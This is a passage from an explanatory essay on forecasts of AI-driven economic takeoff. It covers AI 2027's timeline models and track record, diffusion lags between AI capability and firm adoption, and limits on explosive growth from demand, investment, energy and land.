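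Current uplift is hard to measure. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value in light of a METR study, gives a wait of 44 months, while an uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives 13 months. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing inputs for the full model. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

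The scenario itself has been fairly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, and the mid-2026 update raised the estimate to 70–90%. The AI Futures Project says part of the shortfall arose because it overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, before METR had published its uplift study. An outside count in April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker*, classed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind. Most of the others were still emerging or too early to test. The scenario also predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen.

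This record supports the authors' general expectation of fast progress, but it hardly tests the disputed curve. Without any speed-up from AI research, the exponential curve gives a horizon of about 5 hours after 20 months, and the superexponential curve gives 12. After 40 months, the exponential curve gives 118 hours, and the superexponential curve gives more than 200 years of full-time work. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is consistent with AI speeding up research, but it does not show which curve is right either. The scenario's superhuman coder was not due until March 2027.

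### When a guess is useful

A guessed parameter value is most useful when others can replace it. Anyone who doubts Davidson's λ can enter a lower value on the website. *The practical value of flawed models* describes the superexponential curve as suspicious and sets its probability to about zero in the public code. Assumptions built into a model's structure are harder to correct. Davidson's critic had to rewrite the rule for task difficulty, and the AI Futures Project had to build a new model to include diminishing returns. In both cases, public code let outsiders find problems that the headline dates did not show.

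Using ranges instead of single values helps only if the ranges cover the inputs that matter. The original *AI 2027* model varied many inputs at random but assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take exactly 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the horizon would have become infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30. Lifland added a range for this input in a June 2025 update. But even wide ranges cannot reveal a wrong equation, and von Foerster's 1960 forecast had a narrow error band although its equation was wrong. In December 2025, Lifland moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He had to guess the size of that correction, but he was adjusting for a risk that the simulated range left out.

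The assumptions also affect different parts of the forecast, though none determines how high output eventually gets. Davidson's rule for task difficulty mainly changes when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. Assuming that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last guarantees a singularity unless something interrupts the trend, so evidence of faster near-term progress cannot justify that assumption.

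Better measurements could replace some of the guesses, though METR's time horizon may not be available for much longer. Measuring each doubling requires tasks that take people twice as long, and Kokotajlo worries that METR will have largely given up by 2027. He would rather have a careful study of coding uplift every six months. A few such studies would narrow the 13-to-44-month range considerably, because most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much AI helps engineers today.

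## How long AI takes to spread through firms

Forecasts such as *AI 2027* predict when AI will be able to do a job, but firms may take years longer to start using it for that job. Economists call the delay between when a technology can do a job and when most firms use it for that job a diffusion lag. Many takeoff models leave it out. A critic who stresses this lag can accept a high estimate of software progress and still expect economic growth to stay close to its historical rate for decades.

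### Four steps from a capability to a changed firm

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a long lag in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They split the path from laboratory to economy into four steps. Researchers invent a method, developers build a product with it, people and firms start using the product, and organisations then change how they work. Narayanan's slides of the same title give large language models as an example of the first step and AI code editors as an example of the second. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes the last step as changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms.

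*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes access to an AI capability from use of it, even now that a company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. Its example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer and were far better than ordinary chatbots at hard problems. Almost a year after OpenAI added them, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The example supports the distinction between a capability and a product, but it also shows that one software update can end a lag of nearly a year; retraining staff and redesigning jobs is slower.

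### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The classic example of slow reorganisation is American factories' switch to electricity, which the economic historian Paul David compared in 1990 with the computerisation of offices. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but electric lighting and motors did not reach half of their potential use until the 1920s. Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners put this off because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable.

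Productivity grew faster after the redesign. Devine (1983) found that manufacturing output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to a new kind of factory built around electric power, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, as one would expect from a technology that all of them used. Electricity may not explain the whole surge, since Devine also points to the spread of natural gas and engine fuel in the same years.

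A firm can look less productive than before during such a redesign. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and moves 5 of them to reorganising its work around AI. Its sales fall by about 5%, and official statistics show a drop in productivity because they count the workers' hours but not the better-organised firm their work produces. Once the new system runs, sales rise, but the statistics leave out the earlier investment behind the rise and so overstate productivity growth. The three economists estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

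The J-curve is partly a delay and partly measurement error, and only the delay belongs in a takeoff model. It also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because they could mean either that AI is not helping or that firms are still paying to reorganise. The second explanation cannot hold indefinitely, because if it is right, measured productivity must eventually rise.

### Adoption lags across countries

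Electrification is a single case, but *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In a 2008 draft of the paper, the average was 47 years, the median was 35, and the lags varied enormously. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The lag was on average 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another, and this trend began long before computers.

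Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report. They found that the lag averaged 41 years overall and fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
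|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The 45-year average is a bad forecast for AI in rich countries because it includes many poor countries that adopted late, and because lags have been shrinking. The shortest lags in the table are also misleading. Fink and colleagues measured 4G adoption by the number of people within reach of a network, which is closer to access than to use. Solar power and electric cars took decades to spread, even though their inventors worked in the same era as the pioneers of the personal computer. This suggests that AI in robots could spread much more slowly than AI in software.

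Extrapolating the trend gives very different lags depending on which technologies are included. The equation that Fink and colleagues fitted to all the technologies they studied implies a lag of about 8 years for something invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their equation for inventions since 1990 implies less than 2 years, but it is based only on three generations of mobile network.

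### What a delay does to a growth path

Davidson's 2023 takeoff simulation leaves out the adoption lag by assigning each task to AI as soon as AI can readily do it. Davidson gave a ten-year guess for actual use in a separate post, but it had no effect on the simulation's equations. Jones and Tonetti's model includes the lag only implicitly. Its automation rate of 1.7% a year describes what machines actually did, so it already reflects how slowly firms adopted earlier machines. The rate can't show how much faster automation would become if firms adopted AI more quickly.

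The simplest way to add a lag is to assume that the economy always uses technology that is D years old. With steady growth, this lowers the level of output and leaves its growth rate alone. In Comin and Hobijn's model, the percentage loss of income per person is roughly

D × (growth rate of productivity) / (1 − capital's share of income)

With their American figures of 1.4% and 0.3, each year of delay lowers income by about 2%, so a 2-year delay lowers it by 4% and a 10-year delay by 18%. The same delays lower output far more when growth is fast. If output could grow by 30% a year, an economy 2 years behind would produce 41% less than it could, and one 10 years behind would produce 93% less.

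If growth is explosive, the effect of slow adoption depends on whether AI research is delayed too. Suppose technology grows by 5% a year at first and its growth rate then rises in proportion to its level. Without a delay, the level of technology becomes infinite after 20 years.

| | No delay | 2-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the wider economy waits** | | | |
| Growth reaches 30% a year | year 17 | year 19 | year 27 |
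| Technology becomes infinite | year 20 | year 22 | year 30 |
| **Research waits too** | | | |
| Growth reaches 30% a year | year 17 | year 22 | year 36 |
| Technology becomes infinite | year 20 | never | never |

If AI companies use each new system in their own research immediately, the delay in adoption by firms only shifts the economy's whole curve to a later date. If a new system speeds up research only after firms have adopted it, each round of the feedback loop includes the delay, and growth stays at 5% until the first delay has passed. Like Ord's minimum generation time, a fixed delay of this kind rules out a singularity, but growth still accelerates. A 10-year delay postpones that acceleration by about 20 years.

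However, the delay may shrink as technological progress speeds up. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a firm pays a one-off cost to adopt a new production method, and that cost falls relative to the benefit as better methods appear. Firms therefore wait to adopt a method until the best one available is better by a certain percentage, say 20%. That takes about nine years if technology improves by 2% a year, but only one year if it improves by 20%. The percentage loss from the delay is the same in both cases.

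This would support predictions of explosive growth, but the economists chose their cost formula because it fits an economy that grows steadily, and nobody has tested it at growth of 20% a year. Some parts of a reorganisation, such as training nurses to use a new system or negotiating new contracts, probably take about as long whether technology is improving slowly or quickly.

### The case for decades

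Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call this their median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They expect AI to keep improving, so their argument does not rely on a slowdown. A fair test of their thesis has to look at what firms do with AI, because they don't think the quality of a new model counts for or against it.

Their guide divides the obstacles into two groups. The first is that users have to learn what a tool is good for, which takes time but happens fairly predictably. The second is that institutions have to change, which is much less predictable because many people have to act together. Better computers would not have solved this second problem in American air traffic control, for example, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising.

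Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. Earlier software already sped up the easy parts of office work, and regulation or other outside constraints slow the rest. In some fields, faster work brings no general benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the case may take just as long. This argument overlaps with the one about weak links, but it concerns rules and habits that people could change.

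*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that AI must therefore follow the path of earlier technologies. This objection to the historical analogy is sound, because a technology that eventually replaces workers throughout the economy could start slowly, just as electricity could. We couldn't tell from a slow start which kind of technology AI is.

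The later position is more open to rapid change in AI itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI changes society, but they treat each obstacle as something to work on. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster than doctors can test them, they ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could reorganise their procedures. A modeller who accepts this view should let the lag vary with policy, which makes it harder to predict than a fixed lag.

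### What surveys and payrolls show

Individuals took up ChatGPT faster than firms could reorganise to use it. A popular chart shows it reaching 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison because social networks are of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. ChatGPT's growth also slowed once curious people had tried it, and it took roughly another year to reach 200 million users.

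In late 2024, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. People took it up faster at first than they had the personal computer or the internet, though at work it spread about as fast as the personal computer. About 23% of workers had used it for their job in the previous week, but only 9% used it every working day. The time workers reported saving came to 1.4% of all hours worked in the economy.

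Figures for firms are lower. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms that had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Adoption figures depend heavily on what counts as use. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this count included software that types up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

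The gains can be large when a firm builds AI into a suitable job. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for wider effects in Denmark, linking surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to payroll records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time. By the end of 2024, chatbots had not measurably changed workers' hours or pay, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

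These studies fit the four-step account well. Many people had access, fewer used AI every day, and hardly any employers had changed jobs or pay. But the studies are about chatbots that answer questions, and most of their data come from 2023 to 2025. They are weak evidence about agents that can complete a day's work without help, because an employer can give such an agent a whole task instead of teaching every employee to use a new tool.

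### Whether AI needs less reorganisation

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, debated whether economic growth would reach at least ten times its usual rate, or about 20% a year, for a decade if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI, none of which is decisive alone. Crops need time to grow. Many jobs leave no written record that a machine could learn from, so an AI system might have to learn them at the speed of a human apprentice. Customers may want a live musician or a human teacher, and many professions require a licence. Some industries would escape all these obstacles and advance explosively, but the Baumol effect would soon shrink their share of GDP. By the time society had cleared the first set of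 obstacles, the economy might consist mostly of the activities that AI helps least.

Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and forced firms to change everything around it at the same time. An AI system that can do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once and fit into the existing process, reading the same emails, using the same software and reporting to the same manager. If this is right, the factory owners of 1900 are a misleading precedent, because they had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors.

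AI could also shorten the waits that remain. With a thousand times more thought going into research, engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at nearly the same time instead of improving one design each year. They could also plan more informative experiments and replace some experiments with simulations. Clancy called these arguments speculative, since nobody knows how many experiments simulations can replace or how much researchers can learn from tests run in parallel.

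Besiroglu has the better argument about office work, where a capable agent can use the tools that people already have. Clancy's argument is stronger where the delay comes from outside the firm, from customers, biology or the law. Besiroglu also expects the enormous value of AI to create pressure to remove such obstacles. That is plausible, but greater value does not necessarily shorten the delay. In Comin and Hobijn's model, value has no effect on the delay because the cost of adoption rises with the size of the market.

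Clancy also doubted that growth models can make quantitative forecasts so far outside historical experience. Besiroglu partly agreed, and concluded that any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable. They therefore disagreed more about how much to trust the equations when so many small details are missing than about the equations themselves.

The lag could matter less for AI than it did for electric motors. A factory that bought motors in 1905 was still using them ten years later, but a firm that has reorganised around an AI service gets each new model as soon as the developer releases it. If later models fit the same workflow, the firm goes through the long delay only once and then keeps up with the newest technology, so the economy would start late but catch up quickly. This advantage disappears if each large improvement in AI requires another reorganisation.

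### Laboratories that do not wait

AI companies can use their own systems in research long before a hospital or a bank does. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu says the feedback loop could therefore start in software while people still do most other work. The scenario in *AI 2027* relies on this happening. *Lab vs. Life* notes that superintelligence in that scenario emerges inside one laboratory in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from repeated exchange between research and everyday use.

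The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents roughly quadrupled between August and November 2026, which supports Besiroglu's view. An AI company has skilled users, needs no licence to change its own procedures and can alter a tool that doesn't suit its work, so AI may spread through it in a matter of months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving an AI system's design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. This is mostly true of deployment, but whether it is true of building depends on the skill involved. A laboratory can check a faster algorithm or a mathematical proof on its own computers, but it cannot find out there whether an AI system handles a difficult patient well. Automated research could therefore advance quickly in skills that are quick to test, while progress in others is limited by the need for outside evidence. In the first open-ended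 trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced for Kapoor and colleagues, which suggests that laboratories still have some way to go in automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

The lag in the wider economy therefore matters little at first for a software intelligence explosion, and the upper half of the delay table applies. The lag matters more for loops that run through chip factories and power stations, because those loops need thousands of ordinary firms to work faster. A finite lag doesn't limit what the economy can eventually produce in either case. It would prevent explosive growth only if new obstacles appeared as quickly as firms removed old ones, the scenario Clancy has in mind.

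Researchers can measure the lag without waiting for growth to change. AI companies could publish what share of their business customers use a new capability 6, 12 and 24 months after its release, and for which tasks. Statistical agencies could ask firms whether they have changed jobs and procedures because of AI, and what that cost them. If firms adopted each generation of agents faster than the last, modellers would have good reason to let the lag shrink as AI improves.

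## Demand, investment and physical inputs

Even if firms adopted AI as soon as it could do a job, the economy could not grow by 15% a year unless people bought the extra output and firms built the machines to produce it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) doubt that this will happen soon. They think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15%.

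### Growth rates and levels

Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6%.

| Growth per year | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
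| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Growth would also have to speed up from today's 2%, so growth in later years would have to be even higher. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling within 15 years would require 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

The exercise shows how much change a forecast of double-digit growth implies, but a guess about future wealth is no better as evidence than a guess about growth. In the twentieth century, people in East Asia's fastest-growing economies would probably have underestimated their future wealth, though those countries were catching up with richer ones.

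Moll has also bet on the outcome, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. MacAskill's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%. Growth of 12% would contradict the article but still win Moll the money, so the bet doesn't test the whole argument.

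### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas stress that nothing in standard growth theory rules out such rates. They get a growth explosion from the Solow model, the textbook account of how investment raises output, once machines can replace workers and labour is no longer scarce. In the simplest case, output is then proportional to the stock of capital, and

growth rate = (share of output invested) × (yearly output per dollar of capital) − depreciation

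If it takes $3 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year, then investing 23% of output gives annual growth of 2.7%. Investing 45% gives 10%, and so does investing 23% if capital is about twice as productive.

Moll and Imas think the real economy will not behave this way unless five assumptions all hold:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
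- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology grows explosively.

Earlier sections covered weak links and adoption lags, which determine the speed of automation. Cyber incidents would have to keep getting worse to hold growth down. If they destroyed 5% of output every year, output would be 5% lower but would grow just as fast. To cut growth from 15% to 9%, the share lost would have to rise by about 5 percentage points a year at first. Attacks that destroyed machines would do more lasting damage, because they would act like faster depreciation in the formula.

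Automation and investment alone can produce double-digit growth for a few years, so explosive progress in research may not be necessary. In a model from Anthropic, described below, growth reaches 15% in 2030 although AI has hardly increased the stock of ideas by then.

### Spending on what remains scarce

The Baumol effect could shrink the share of spending that goes to the goods AI automates. Farming once made up about half of GDP and now makes up a couple of percent, according to a passage quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*.

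Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI automates. Productivity in those goods rises by 30% a year, compared with 2% for everything else, and the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5.

| Year | Share of spending on automated goods | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 35% | 12% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 20 | 8% | 4% |

Overall growth falls by three quarters, even though the automated half never slows down, because people spend a growing share of their money on the other goods. For growth to stay in double digits, AI would have to keep automating the remaining goods. If people readily swapped human services for cheap AI ones, such as a tutor for an app, the automated share of spending could rise instead.

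Some goods might never be automated because buyers want a person involved. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas calls the market for these goods the relational sector and expects it to become scarce relative to everything else. Moll and Imas also name messy jobs and scarce physical inputs as possible limits on automation.

Modellers can represent this shift in spending with a low σ, but a lasting preference for human work, which better machines would not remove, is harder to model. Official statistics record what households buy, so economists can track whether spending moves in this direction.

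### Who buys the output

If wages collapse, most people may be unable to afford what machines produce. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

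In a numerical version, workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. People also buy 38 units of goods whatever they earn. If labour receives 60% of income, people on average spend 62% of extra income, and output is

38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

If labour's share falls to 5%, the average share of extra income that is spent falls to 23.5%. Even if lower prices raise basic purchases from 38 to 40, output drops to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

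This version assumes that owners' savings don't fund investment, though savings normally do. Imas also calculates that keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. Imas considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear.

However, an economy where machines can build more machines may offer many such investments. With the simple formula above, investing half of output gives growth of almost 12%. The same shift of income from workers to owners could therefore either leave firms without customers or fund explosive growth. Which happens depends on whether firms expect new machines to earn a profit, and so on whether they think someone will eventually want the goods.

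The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde has modelled the more optimistic case. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that annual growth reaches 11.7% in one simulation when households choose how much to save, but only 2.2% with the same technology if saving stays at 23%. Saving rises in the model mainly because automation moves income to owners of capital. The model also implies that households living hand to mouth would suffer a loss equivalent to between two fifths and two thirds of their consumption.

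Seth Benzell and colleagues reached the opposite result in a model where falling wages reduce saving, so the capital stock shrinks. The disagreement is partly about who saves. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mostly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live on income from capital, which favours Fernández-Villaverde's version.

Imas concludes that automation probably won't shrink the economy, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would respond to a collapse in wages. Weak demand could still push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. Most takeoff models cannot show this effect, because they calculate what the economy can produce and assume that someone buys it.

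### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE is a detailed attempt to connect AI development with investment and the wider economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) divides the model into three modules:

- **AI development** turns spending on chips, chip factories and research into effective compute.
- **Automation** uses the effective compute for training to set which tasks AI can do, and the effective compute for running AI to set how many digital workers do them.
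- **The economy** combines people, digital workers and capital to produce output, part of which pays for more AI.

In the model, adjustment costs make it more expensive to expand data centres and other capital quickly than slowly. The model has displaced workers either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force for good. Real workers would fall between these cases, so the two give a range. Users can also add an input, such as land, whose supply cannot grow.

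In GATE, a hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of one representative consumer's consumption over time. With only one consumer, the model cannot represent income shifting from people who spend to people who save, so it assumes that someone buys the output.

With its default settings, GATE produces growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, consider the model's prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They therefore added three frictions: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers do not find new work. With these frictions, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, but it still exceeded 30% around the point of full automation.

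GATE's most surprising result is that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would take over much of what they produce. Spending $25 trillion could easily pay off if it brought full automation forward by a year.

Actual spending is far below GATE's figure for 2025. Jayadev and Mason report in *Green Energy, AI, and Planning* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend more than $1.5 trillion on new data centres in the coming year. That is a quarter of all American fixed investment, but only about a seventeenth of GATE's figure.

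Potlogea and Ho considered several explanations for the gap:

- AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits. In GATE this barely changes initial investment.
- Investors may doubt how much AI can automate. Adding this doubt as well lowers investment to about 15% of world output, which is still enormous.
- Investors may expect regulation, special taxes or high costs for automating physical work.
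- Investors may avoid unfamiliar risks, follow one another or expect the future to resemble the past.
- The model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

GATE predicts far more AI investment in 2025 than actually occurred. The GATE paper does not establish which explanation for this gap matters most, but it treats the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap may be stronger evidence against the model, since investment in 2025 is one of its few predictions that can already be checked. GATE also leaves out adoption lags, robotics and market power, all of which would lower the return on investment. But it also omits a software explosion and technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster.

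Economists can also estimate how much growth would justify actual investment. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, one such study finds that AI companies' spending is justified if productivity in the AI sector rises by about 170%. In the study's moderate scenario, this adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. The highest estimate is 58 points, but it relies on further booms that the brief calls speculative. Companies are therefore betting on a very large boom in AI, but not necessarily on explosive growth in the whole economy.

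### What makes Anthropic's scenario extreme

In September 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a model that allows for unemployment and a limited supply of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe three possible states of the US economy in 2030, without assigning them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
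| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
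| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Most of the difference between the scenarios is in the share of work that AI affects, which is the product of the first two rows. It is 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI more than doubles productivity in this work. All three inputs have to rise at once, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. A growth rate of 15.4% would be just enough for MacAskill's side to win the bet.

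The fast growth in 2030 comes from AI spreading quickly through cognitive work, not from a self-sustaining explosion. AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks still hold back research. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a singularity. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound. The model stops in 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

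In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. The model starts with capital worth 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP. Building it in three and a half years would take additional investment of about half of GDP every year. The American data-centre spending that Jayadev and Mason report is only about 5% of GDP.

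Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a more flexible supply of capital than historical saving rates would support. They argue that investors around the world can pay for computing hardware and that it takes only a year or two to build. The extreme scenario raises GDP by 32% under their assumption, by 21% with a less flexible supply, and by 43% with an unlimited supply.

Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that the model leaves out whether anyone can afford the output. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot show how job losses could reduce demand and so cause more job losses. But total labour income in the extreme scenario is about the same as it would have been without AI, because higher pay in other jobs makes up for losses among cognitive workers. The whole gain in GDP goes to owners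 of capital, and it is less than the investment the scenario needs. That economy would run short of savings before it ran short of buyers, unless firms held back investment because they feared weak demand.

### Energy, chips and land

Money alone cannot produce the new capital, because data centres and factories also need electricity, chips, sites and time. AI uses little electricity so far. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) starts from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which show that the company spent about $8 billion on the data centres that answered users' queries. Their electricity use was small and would stay small if demand grew at high but plausible rates. It would not stay small if demand grew fast enough to justify AI companies' market values.

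Forecasts of data centres' electricity use are hard to reconcile with recent growth in AI computing capacity. Haver Analytics reports that international energy agencies expect data centres to use roughly twice as much electricity by 2030. But American AI computing capacity more than tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, and four more years of tripling would increase it 81-fold. If electricity use only doubled, more efficient chips and a larger share of data centres devoted to AI would have to provide the remaining 40-fold increase. Otherwise, either electricity use will rise faster than the agencies expect, or computing capacity will grow more slowly than it has recently.

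In *Proof Pending*, the investment firm AllianceBernstein expects physical constraints to slow and prolong the building boom, but not to stop it. The firm also reports that AI companies raised their spending plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026, and warns that the largest companies may not generate enough cash to pay for those plans after 2027.

Land and natural resources are a more lasting limit, since AI cannot create more of them, as Conversable Economist points out. Trammell and Korinek show that the effect depends on how easily other inputs can replace them. If resources always receive 5% of income and machines can do all the work, the long-run growth rate is

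growth of output = (growth of technology) / 0.05

Technology that improves by 1% a year then gives output growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when output also depends on a fixed number of workers. Fixed resources prevent an explosion in this case unless technological progress accelerates, but growth is still extremely fast.

If other inputs are poor substitutes for resources, output has a ceiling. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a starting resource share of 5%, unlimited machines could raise output only 20-fold. With an elasticity of 0.3, they could raise it only 3.6-fold. An economy growing by 15% a year would reach that limit in about nine years, and would then have to find more resources or use them more efficiently to keep growing.

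Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun. That leaves plenty of room for ordinary growth, but energy use would reach the sunlight limit in about 60 years if it grew by 15% a year, and in about 12 if it doubled every year. A low share of income today is also weak evidence of how quickly miners and power companies could expand.

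### Machines that build machines

Some researchers reply that robots could build the missing factories, power stations and data centres, as well as more robots. Damon Binder makes this case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published by AI Frontiers. He assumes that AI can do all cognitive work but that no other new technology appears. Growth then depends on how fast machines can build more machines.

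Binder estimates this speed from input-output tables, in which the American government records what every industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that these tables can be used to trace each product's whole supply chain, including the steel in a machine and the electricity used to make the steel. If a set of factories can produce a second set and all the necessary supplies in one year, the economy can double every year. Binder's main result is a doubling time of about a year.

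*The industrial explosion* reaches a similar figure for robot factories that use current physical technology. It expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. It estimates that in this stage, more productive workers could double physical output, better-run organisations could triple it, and people moving into manual work could double it again. Together, these changes would increase output roughly tenfold.

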